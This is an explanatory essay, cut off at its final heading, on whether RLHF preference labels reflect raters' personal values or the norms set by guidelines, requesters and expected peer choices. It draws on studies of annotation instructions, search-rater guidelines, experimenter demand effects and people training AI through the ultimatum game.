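# Whether AI Preference Data Records Raters' Own Values or the Norms of the Task

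## How preference labels are made and what they might record

Preference data record people's judgments about which of several AI outputs is best. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to compare answers and then train the model to give the kind of answer those people picked. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare the answers are raters, also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers. The requester sets the task and accepts or rejects the work.

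Preference labels may record the norms of the task rather than what raters themselves value. Raters are doing a paid job, usually under written guidelines, and can pick an answer because the guidelines favour it, because the requester seems to want it, or because they expect everyone else to pick it. Papers often describe the labels as "human preferences" or "human values", which may therefore be inaccurate.

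### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor about a mild headache that has lasted two days. The model produces two responses. The blunt one says probably not, and suggests taking a painkiller and seeing a doctor if the headache gets worse or lasts another week. The cautious one goes through possible causes, says that only a professional can rule out the serious ones, and recommends an appointment. The rater personally prefers the blunt answer but picks the cautious one, because the job's guidelines reward caution in medical matters and the rater expects colleagues to choose it too.

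Raters often compare two responses on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers then usually discard the grades and keep only which response the rater preferred. The resulting preference label, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as $(x, y^+, y^-)$, records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason for the choice.

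*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, describes the standard procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Then they ranked the model's outputs, between four and nine per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more labels than prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

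OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The number is higher for responses that raters would probably choose. In the last step, the main model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The raters' labels affect this step only through the reward model, which applies the patterns it learned from them to prompts the raters never read. For example, if raters tended to pick cautious answers about headaches, the main model may also become more cautious about rashes.

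Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of the raters' role, that almost every question about that role also applies to these methods.

RLHF is also only one part of training now. According to the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while tasks with checkable answers use automatic rewards. AI models also do some of the comparing, and *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book, says the exact balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. But people still do this work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" to test and improve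 its results.

### The choice formula and the rater it assumes

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is a response's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$ over all pairs.

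The formula assumes a model of how raters choose. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes each annotator as choosing by their own reward function, with some noise that matters most when the two responses are close. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a population version, in which each label is a random draw from what people in general prefer, and says that developers of mainstream reward models have relied on this version "(unconsciously)".

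People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores for the three responses can reproduce. Raters also differ from one another, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them. Pooling everyone's choices therefore doesn't yield a neutral "human preference", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The resulting score depends partly on whose comparisons the developers sampled and how they fitted the model.

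A rater may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This is an extreme case from a small set of 44 inconsistent ratings. The researchers also accept that the usual assumptions are reasonable when one response is clearly better, but it isn't obvious that the headache question has a clearly better response.

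These criticisms mostly concern raters who are noisy, inconsistent or unlike each other, and the rater in the headache example is none of these. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds to the formula a term for the rater's commitment, equal to 1 for the ideal rater and 0 for one who labels at random. Someone who conscientiously applies a guideline they disagree with could score 1. The formula fits such a person well, because $r$ can stand for any standard the rater applies consistently, whether it is their own or someone else's.

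### Four things a choice can express

A choice can express the rater's own value, meaning what the rater would judge better if no instruction, payment or audience influenced the answer. Some requesters ask for this fairly directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided presenting more personalised answers as desirable. Even then, the preferences were not very stable. When ten participants repeated the task three days later, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called a response "much" better, and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

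A preference label can also reflect a written rule. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, legal annotators wrote a rubric for what a sound answer must contain. Software scored the candidate answers, using a language model to apply the rubric where simple rules were not enough. A human annotator then checked each pair against the rubric. The test set includes only pairs on which the human check and the automatic preference agreed. An annotator who privately found the losing answer more useful could not record that view in the data.

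When no rule covers a case, raters may guess what the requester wants. Coyne describes a job deliberately designed this way, in which raters answer as they think the system's designers would, extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Raters may instead predict what other people will say, and the correct prediction can be an answer they dislike.

The wording of the question can push raters towards one of these readings. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A bare request to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits any reading. Real instructions can also mix the readings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reproduces part of what OpenAI told its raters for the final evaluation. Raters were to prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly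 more truthful or harmless one, except in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice, so a real rule supports the cautious headache answer. But for borderline cases, the same instructions told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which sounds like a request for their own taste.

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This change in priorities came from OpenAI's instructions, so it isn't evidence that the raters' own values changed.

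A task norm is the standard a rater believes the task calls for. Raters can base it on a written rule, a guess at what the requester wants, or a prediction of how other raters will answer. When the organisation commissioning the labels sets that standard, it is an institutional norm.

### Why the label cannot tell them apart

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed terms for this kind of situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains, a personal normative belief is a person's own view of what ought to be done. An empirical expectation is a belief about what enough other people do. A normative expectation is a belief about what enough other people think one ought to do. The headache rater can hold all three at once, believing that the blunt answer is the right one to give, that colleagues will choose the cautious one, and that they would disapprove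 of anyone who didn't.

Bicchieri asks which of these a person's choice depends on. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, use the example of umbrellas. Everyone carries one in the rain and expects others to, but nobody does it because others do. By contrast, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that others follow it and think they should. The same act can depend on other people in one case and not in another. Bicchieri and Dimant note that many Muslim women wear a veil proudly as a sign of faith, while others in strict countries may wear one only for fear of sanctions.

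The fit with rating work is loose in places. A taste for blunt answers is not quite a belief about what ought to be done, and a requester who controls the pay is not a community of peers. A rater may also follow a written rule out of a personal conviction that one should do a job as agreed. But the point about dependence carries over, and the headache example shows it:

| What the rater goes by | The thought behind the choice | Label | What would change the choice |
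|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | The blunt answer is more use to this person | Blunt preferred | A change of mind about the answers |
| Written rule | The guidelines put caution first in medical matters | Cautious preferred | A new guideline |
| Guess at the requester's wish | The company won't want its chatbot to wave away a symptom | Cautious preferred | A hint that the company likes directness |
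| Prediction of other raters | Most colleagues will pick the cautious answer | Cautious preferred | News that colleagues pick the blunt one |

If a hundred such raters apply a standard that puts the cautious answer two points ahead of the blunt one, then by the Bradley-Terry formula about 88 will choose the cautious answer and 12 the blunt one. A reward model fitted to those labels will find a gap of $\ln(88/12)$, which is almost exactly 2, whether the raters all followed the guideline, all guessed at the company's wishes, all predicted each other's choices, or were a mixture. If they had gone by their own values, with the blunt answer one point ahead, only about 27 would have chosen the cautious one. But a developer who sees 88 cautious labels needs further evidence to work out why the raters chose caution or what they privately like, because a hundred people who sincerely prefer caution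 would produce the same 88.

Agreement among raters doesn't show that the labels record their own values either. The *Social Norms* entry describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Researchers call this kind of shared misjudgment pluralistic ignorance. Raters could in principle make the same mistake, with each preferring the blunt answer but choosing the cautious one because they think the other raters prefer it. Nearly all the labels would then favour the cautious answer, even though none of the raters preferred it.

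### What hangs on the difference

If the cautious labels come from a guideline, even a thousand of them reflect roughly one opinion, that of whoever wrote it, so they are poor evidence that people value caution in a medical answer. They also go out of date when the company changes its policy, which labels recording the raters' own values would not. The guideline may still be a good one, since caution may be the better policy for a chatbot that cannot examine anybody, and whether raters should report their own values at all is a separate dispute. But a model trained on these labels may have learned one organisation's rules as paid workers understood them, which makes the claim that it is aligned with human values questionable.

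In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to raters' preferences, which had been influenced by the instructions, the paid job and the identity of the employer. They said that, through the instructions, they had also aligned it to their own preferences. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, before listing some possibilities. The researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from an instruction to reward "epistemic humility", which raters had applied and the reward model had learned, but they did not test this.

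Outsiders can rarely tell whether the preference data behind current models records raters' own values or the instructions they were given. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the state of the field, Lambert lists whether annotators follow instructions or their own values among the open questions, and notes that data buyers and vendors agree on detailed instructions that people outside the lab usually don't see.

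## What written guidelines do to raters' answers

Researchers can test what instructions do by writing different versions, giving them to similar raters and comparing the labels. Two such experiments used tweets, outfits, school meals and photographs of dogs instead of chatbot answers. The task was still close to preference labelling, since raters looked at an item and picked a label, and some knew more than others about the standard the requester had in mind.

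A guideline changes what a rater has to decide. Without one, choosing the better answer to the headache question is a matter of opinion, and two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the company adds a rule that, for any medical symptom, the better answer is the one that recommends seeing a professional. A rater now only has to check each answer for that recommendation. It no longer matters whether the advice is useful to someone with a mild headache, and a rater who picks the blunt answer has made a mistake.

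Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two ways of collecting labels in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In descriptive annotation, requesters ask raters for their personal judgment, so the labels work like a very detailed survey of beliefs. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, requesters write one belief into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it. A social media company needs these labels if it wants software to enforce its content policy.

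Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement between raters is a fault to repair, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Under descriptive annotation, it may be what the researcher wanted to learn, or it may come from carelessness, and the labels alone don't show which. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they want requesters to choose one and say which. They reviewed 11 datasets labelled for hate speech and other abuse and found two that didn't clearly fit either approach. One gave raters a short definition of hate speech but still left them to judge things like the writer's intent.

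### Two hundred tweets and three sets of instructions

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

The researchers asked the opinion group about their own feelings and told them to disregard whether other people would find the post hateful. They asked the guidelines group whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, told them to disregard their personal feelings, and let them open a detailed document setting out the criteria. The definition group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, such as women, or someone for belonging to one.

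| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for luck. If $P_o$ is the agreement that researchers observe and $P_e$ is what they would expect by chance, then

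$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction can be large. If raters call 80% of posts harmless, for instance, two of them labelling at random in that proportion will agree 68% of the time, and an observed agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only about 0.19.

With long, detailed guidelines, people who disagreed widely about what they personally found hateful could produce nearly uniform labels. Röttger and colleagues conclude that such guidelines can get raters to apply a specified belief instead of their own.

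The definition group's result is more surprising. Its members were asked about criteria and given a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people reporting their feelings did. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them, which is better evidence that the definition group fell back on personal views. Low agreement alone could have meant that they were trying to apply the definition and finding it hard, but then one might expect different posts to divide them. A requester who words a question as if it were about a rule, but explains the rule in only a sentence or two, may still be collecting opinions.

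The researchers designed the experiment to bring out disagreement. They took tweets from an older collection in which three people had labelled each post, and kept only those that had split the labellers two to one. They also put ten men and ten women in each group because they expected the sexes to differ. The guidelines would have had less disagreement to remove on ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues note that raters can agree very closely on collections of clear hate and clear non-hate, even with minimal guidelines.

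The comparison between the guidelines group and the definition group also has a flaw. Only the guidelines group was told to set personal feelings aside, and that instruction may have produced some of the rise in agreement. The criteria probably produced most of it, because it is hard to see how people could converge on the same labels just by ignoring their feelings, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

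### Whether high agreement means that raters followed a norm

Written guidelines can raise agreement by making the question clearer, so a kappa of 0.78 does not prove that raters gave up their own values and followed the requester's. Suppose a tweet viciously insults a football referee. Two raters may both think it vile and both see that it attacks one man over one decision. The first labels it hateful because it is full of hate, and the second labels it not hateful because they take the word to mean attacks on groups. Once a guideline defines "hateful", their labels match, although neither has changed or suppressed an opinion about the tweet.

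The definition group's results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because agreement stayed low even though the definition settled the point about the referee. But the definition didn't specify what counts as "abusive", and the long document may have cleared up many ambiguities that one sentence could not.

Random assignment allows a firmer conclusion because the two groups should hold similar views on average. If 14 of the 20 people in the opinion group call a post hateful, while all 20 in the guidelines group say it meets the criteria, about six people in the guidelines group would probably have said no if asked for their own view. Those six people's labels are a poor record of what they would have said for themselves, whether the guidelines overrode a value or only settled the meaning of a word.

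If the guidelines only clarified a word, the labels may still rest on the raters' own sense of what is abusive, so which of the two happened matters to a company that wants to know what people value. Röttger and colleagues did not also ask the guidelines group for their personal views, so they cannot say how often raters labelled a post against those views. A better test would use a guideline that most raters think is wrong. If they still applied it almost unanimously, greater clarity about their own opinions could not explain the agreement.

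### Reporting facts and finding a violation

Guidelines often name features, such as obscene language, and attach a verdict to each. A rater who sees such a feature may still not find a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people are more lenient when they know they are judging a violation.

Balagopalan and colleagues call labels "descriptive" when raters report facts about an item, and "normative" when raters judge whether somebody has broken a rule. Röttger and colleagues instead use "descriptive" for labels that give raters' personal judgment. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that, by their own definition, both approaches in the earlier paper are descriptive, because whether a post is hateful is a question of (subjective) fact. "Factual" and "verdict" are less confusing names for their two conditions.

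The researchers invented four codes, each with three prohibited features. Under the pet code for an apartment building, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The other codes covered clothing in an office or school, school meals, and comments in an online forum. Raters in the factual condition said whether each feature was present, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers then counted a violation whenever a rater had marked any feature as present. Raters in the verdict condition read the code, said whether the item violated it and marked which features justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 images or comments, with 20 raters per item in each condition, and the study recruited 3,373 people.

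Violations were more common in the factual condition than in the verdict condition under all four codes, so applying a rule involves more than spotting features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, raters in the verdict condition were also less likely to report that the feature was present, so they were not simply seeing the features and then excusing them.

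The two conditions differed most on borderline items. For meals, they differed significantly on 37.8% of all items, and on 63.3% of those where at least a fifth of the factual raters dissented. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, so the gaps would probably be smaller in a random sample of meals or dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether raters in the verdict condition answered differently because they understood the question better, since "high skin exposure" means something different at a party than at the office. They ran the factual condition again with the purpose explained but without showing raters the rule. Raters were told, for instance, that the aim was to identify dogs that would not be out of place in small indoor spaces. The difference from the verdict condition remained under all four codes, and for meals and dogs the explanation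 made no significant difference to the factual answers. A clearer question therefore doesn't account for the gap, although it might account for much of the agreement in the hate speech experiment, where the guidelines supplied far more detail.

The researchers suggest that raters gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong finding of violation may harm someone, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. This is an interpretation, as they didn't ask raters for their reasons. None of the codes told raters to be lenient, so the leniency must have come from the raters' own sense of fairness or their beliefs about how rule enforcers should behave. When a company has raters apply a written rule, the labels also reflect the raters' attitude to enforcing rules.

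The difference carried over into AI models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against human raters' verdicts on new items. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%.

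Something similar might happen with chatbots. A developer could ask raters to record whether an answer names a drug or omits a warning, then calculate from their responses which answers break the medical policy. A model trained on those labels could be stricter than the raters would have been if they had judged the answers against the policy directly.

### Google's instructions to its search raters

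Google's manual for the raters who judge its search results, *General Guidelines* (2025), is an example of instructions that exclude personal opinion. The edition of 11 September 2025 has 182 pages and was still current in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. It includes examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results.

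Google tells raters to base their ratings on the manual's instructions and examples, not on their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views", unless a task indicates otherwise. It also tells them to use their best judgment and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. According to Google's public overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), there are about 16,000 raters, who all work for outside vendors and must pass a test on the guidelines.

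According to the overview, some pages strike people as one-sided or distasteful but don't count as harmful under the guidelines. Raters have to follow the guidelines' definition of harm, so they can't give a page the lowest rating just because they find it repellent.

In the same overview, Google describes a task where raters compare two sets of search results side by side and say which they "prefer" and why. But the company has ruled out personal preferences, so "prefer" here has to mean something like judge better by Google's standards.

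Those standards are in turn partly guesses about other people. In a blog post about an earlier revision, Google (2015) wrote that the guidelines "reflect what Google thinks search users want". Raters then guess what the person searching wanted. In one example in the overview, somebody in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman". A page about the Turkish city of that name gets the lowest score for usefulness, because almost nobody searching from Anaheim would want it. A rater who is personally interested in Turkish cities should give it the same score.

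Raters still use some personal judgment, since Google also wants them to draw on their experience as ordinary web users in their area. The manual shows what Google asks for, which may not be what every rater does. But a rater who follows it faithfully combines Google's written rules with a prediction about local users, and has little room to express their own values.

### Cases the rules don't settle

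Even 182 pages of guidelines can't settle every case, so raters need the "best judgment" that Google asks for. Rules can also conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters to judges, who have to decide cases in which legal principles conflict or give no answer. They call the freedom this leaves a rater "discretion."

Pairs of AI responses fall into three kinds under a set of written principles. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. In indifference, no principle favours either response. The headache answers are a conflict if a company asks raters to reward both directness and referrals to professionals. A rater then has to decide which principle matters more without guidance from either one.

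To see how common such cases are, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on rules for chatbots, including being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They had the language model GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured in pairs from two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In those pairs, the HH-RLHF raters tended to choose responses favoured by principles such as rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism, and to reject responses favoured by being helpful or obedient. This is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm, though no principle prevailed every time.

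Human labels also went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, which were applied to their work years later, and Anthropic had largely left its raters to their own intuitions about harm. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have misread some of the pairs. The labels often don't match one reasonable-looking list of principles, but this doesn't establish how raters treat guidelines they actually have in front of them.

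Writing more rules is only a partial remedy. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles leaves fewer pairs of responses that no principle decides, but is also likely to create new conflicts between principles. Narrower principles conflict less but can leave more pairs undecided.

Raters may fill some of these gaps from the examples that come with the rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing how well software understands language. Online workers had written the questions or similar items in these datasets after reading instructions with an average of eight examples. The researchers found the most common phrasing in each set of examples, then searched for it in the workers' items. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' items used that phrasing.

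One dataset was meant to test common sense about how long events last. All of its examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, though duration questions can be phrased in many other ways. In five of the datasets, the dominant phrasing was even more common in the workers' items than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues compared items that workers wrote with and without examples for two of the datasets, and the dominant phrasing was much rarer without them, which suggests that the tasks alone did not produce it. The examples evidently worked as instructions, although the requesters probably meant them as illustrations.

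These workers were writing questions. A rater who chooses between two finished answers has no wording to copy, but could still pick up a tendency from the examples. If the longer answer wins in every example, raters may start to favour long answers, even if no rule mentions length.

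## How raters respond to unstated expectations

When the guidelines don't cover a case, raters may guess what the requester wants from other clues, such as the company's name or the kind of prompts it sends. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in psychology and economics, where participants also do an unfamiliar task for someone whose purposes they can partly guess. Researchers call it a demand effect when people answer differently because of what they think the person asking wants.

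### Orne's cooperative subjects

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, gave the classic account. While planning a study of hypnosis, Orne looked for a task so tedious that unhypnotized people would soon refuse to continue. Each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually and left. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still worked for several hours. Afterwards they explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, and Orne called the work highly informal.

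Orne thought that volunteers want research to succeed and want to be a "good subject". They treat the experiment partly as a puzzle, trying to work out the hypothesis and then behave in a way that supports it. He believed they do this largely without conscious intent. People who have guessed the purpose also have a reason to hide that they guessed, since admitting it might make their data useless. If raters are similar, asking them isn't enough to find out whether they were guessing what the requester wanted.

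Orne also suspected that clues about what the experimenter hopes for influence people most when they aren't obvious. Someone fully aware of those hopes may "lean over backwards to be honest". This makes it harder to interpret the later experiments, which measured demand effects by telling people outright what the researchers expected or wanted.

### How far a researcher's wishes move people's answers

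Demand effects are hard to measure because nobody can see what participants would have done without them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, dealt with this problem by openly pushing participants in both directions. Suppose people give a stranger $3 on average after a message that asks for less, and $4 after a message that asks for more. If both messages are stronger than any hint already in the experiment, the average amount people would give without any influence lies between $3 and $4.

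The researchers ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, including sharing money, making a risky investment and repeatedly pressing two keys. In the weak version of the message, participants were told that the researchers expected people who read the instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. Other participants read the same message with "less" in place of "more". The strong version began "You will do us a favor if you" and asked participants to do more, or less, than they normally would.

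| Message | Average gap between "more" and "less" | Range across tasks | Equivalent shares choosing the cautious headache answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.29 | 47% and 53% |
| Strong | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 | 38% and 62% |

The last column converts the averages into choices between the blunt and cautious answers to the headache question. The conversion assumes that raters' leanings form a bell curve and split evenly between the two answers when there is no message. None of the 11 tasks involved comparing texts, so these shares only give a sense of scale.

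For most tasks, the effect of the weak messages was too small to distinguish from zero, and de Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. But a direct request had a large effect. In one experiment, people did the same task twice, with a strong message only the second time. About 65% changed their answer in the direction the researchers asked for, 30% didn't change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

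The researchers describe such a person with a simple model:

$$U(a) = v(a) + \varphi\, E[h]\, a$$

Here $a$ is the answer on a numerical scale, and $v(a)$ is how good that answer seems to the person when they ignore the researcher. The variable $h$ is 1 if the researcher wants a high answer and −1 if they want a low one, and $E[h]$ is what the person expects $h$ to be. The weight $\varphi$ is how much the person cares about pleasing the researcher. The person gives the answer that makes $U$ largest.

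The headache rater could be such a person. Suppose the scale runs from −3 (blunt much better) to 3 (cautious much better), and the rater's own opinion is −1. If $v$ falls with the square of the distance from that opinion, so that $v(a) = -\tfrac{k}{2}(a+1)^2$, the best answer is

$$a = -1 + \frac{\varphi}{k} E[h]$$

where $k$ is how much the rater minds misreporting their opinion. Take $\varphi/k = 2$. A rater who is 75% sure that the company wants caution has $E[h] = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and reports no preference. At 90% the answer is 0.6, so the rater now favours the cautious response. A rater who minds misreporting four times as much would answer −0.6 and still favour the blunt one. Demand effects should therefore be largest where raters have only a weak opinion, which is also where their choices are least stable.

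### Survey respondents who knew the hypothesis

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) found even less of an effect. The researchers repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some respondents what they hoped to find. In one experiment, which was fairly close to preference labelling, respondents chose which of two news items they would rather read. Some were told that the researchers expected people to choose outlets friendly to their own party, and others that the researchers expected them to choose outlets critical of it, since people often say they want to be open-minded.

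Neither message detectably changed how much an outlet's politics affected people's choices. In an earlier survey with the same news task, respondents who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, as Orne might have predicted, but the effect was borderline and did not recur. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answering as the researchers expected. The bonus changed the results of some experiments but made no detectable difference on average.

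Many respondents may not have taken the message in. Without being told the hypothesis, 33% picked the right one from a list. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other, so many people still got it wrong minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports the view of Sood, a survey researcher, that inattention explains the lack of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson also mention inattention as a possible reason. If a message informs only a fifth of its readers, a shift of ten percentage points among those people appears as a shift of two points overall.

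Another difference from de Quidt and colleagues is that Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes the gap in answers between two versions of a survey, because political scientists draw their conclusions from that gap. If a wish to please raised everyone's answers equally, the gap would stay the same, but a reward model would still be affected because it learns from the answers themselves.

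### Why paid raters may respond more strongly

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later overview of the field, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Researchers often disguise what a study is about, for instance, or show each person only one version of it. A company that collects preference labels can't easily do the same, because raters know that they are helping to build a product and often know what kind.

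Raters also depend on requesters for pay and future work. On Mechanical Turk, requesters can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and many tasks are open only to workers with a high approval rate. Mummolo and Peterson chose the site for their first surveys because they thought its workers would be especially attentive to what requesters expect.

Evidence from one-off studies doesn't suggest that experienced crowd workers respond more strongly to researchers' expectations than other people do. De Quidt and colleagues gave some of their tasks to about 3,000 members of a panel that resembled the US population and had less experience of such studies. The panel members responded to messages conveying the researchers' expectations roughly as strongly as Mechanical Turk workers did. But apart from a 25-cent bonus, pay in these studies didn't depend on pleasing the researchers, and participants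 had little reason to expect that doing so would bring them more work. Someone who compares chatbot answers for the same company for months has more time to learn its tastes, and could lose a steady income if it dislikes their labels. These experiments didn't test such a relationship, where demand effects could be considerably larger.

A demand effect does not always make a label faulty. A psychologist who studies generosity wants to know how generous participants are, so their efforts to please spoil the result. But a company may want raters to anticipate its wishes, as in the job that Coyne describes. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which the researcher stands in for an employer, where the pressure to please an employer may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. A demand effect becomes a problem when someone describes the resulting labels as the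 raters' own values.

### Refusing money to teach an AI

Raters also know that an AI will learn from their answers, and this can change what they choose even when nobody tells them what it should learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often turn down a small share as unfair.

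In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would play against in a later session. These participants also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder of the training in every round. They refused more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. Refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, because participants received only 5% of their takings from one randomly chosen round.

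People who refused unfair offers while training an AI for themselves may have been hoping to get better offers later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would only play against other people. This group refused unfair offers about as often as the people training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused more often than the control group. According to TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, the results were very similar when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

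Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They also invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had trained an AI the first time still refused more unfair offers. The researchers concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

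In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same three researchers set fairness against self-interest more directly. This time, participants trained an AI that would respond to offers, and some of them expected to make offers to it later. The profitable strategy was to accept low offers, which earned money at once and taught the AI to do the same. Participants who were training the AI refused unfair offers anyway, so a plan to make more money later can't explain their behaviour.

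A demand effect might explain some of the difference between the training and control groups in the 2023 experiments. Only the training group saw the webcam and the reminders, which may have made them feel watched or suggested that the researchers cared about fairness. In experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, people responding to offers in the ultimatum game were among the most easily influenced participants, and weak hints about the researchers' wishes moved them by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The test statistics in the 2023 paper imply gaps of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. Although the two measures aren't quite the same, a weak hint probably wouldn't produce gaps that large, but a strong one could.

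### Two readings of choices made to teach an AI

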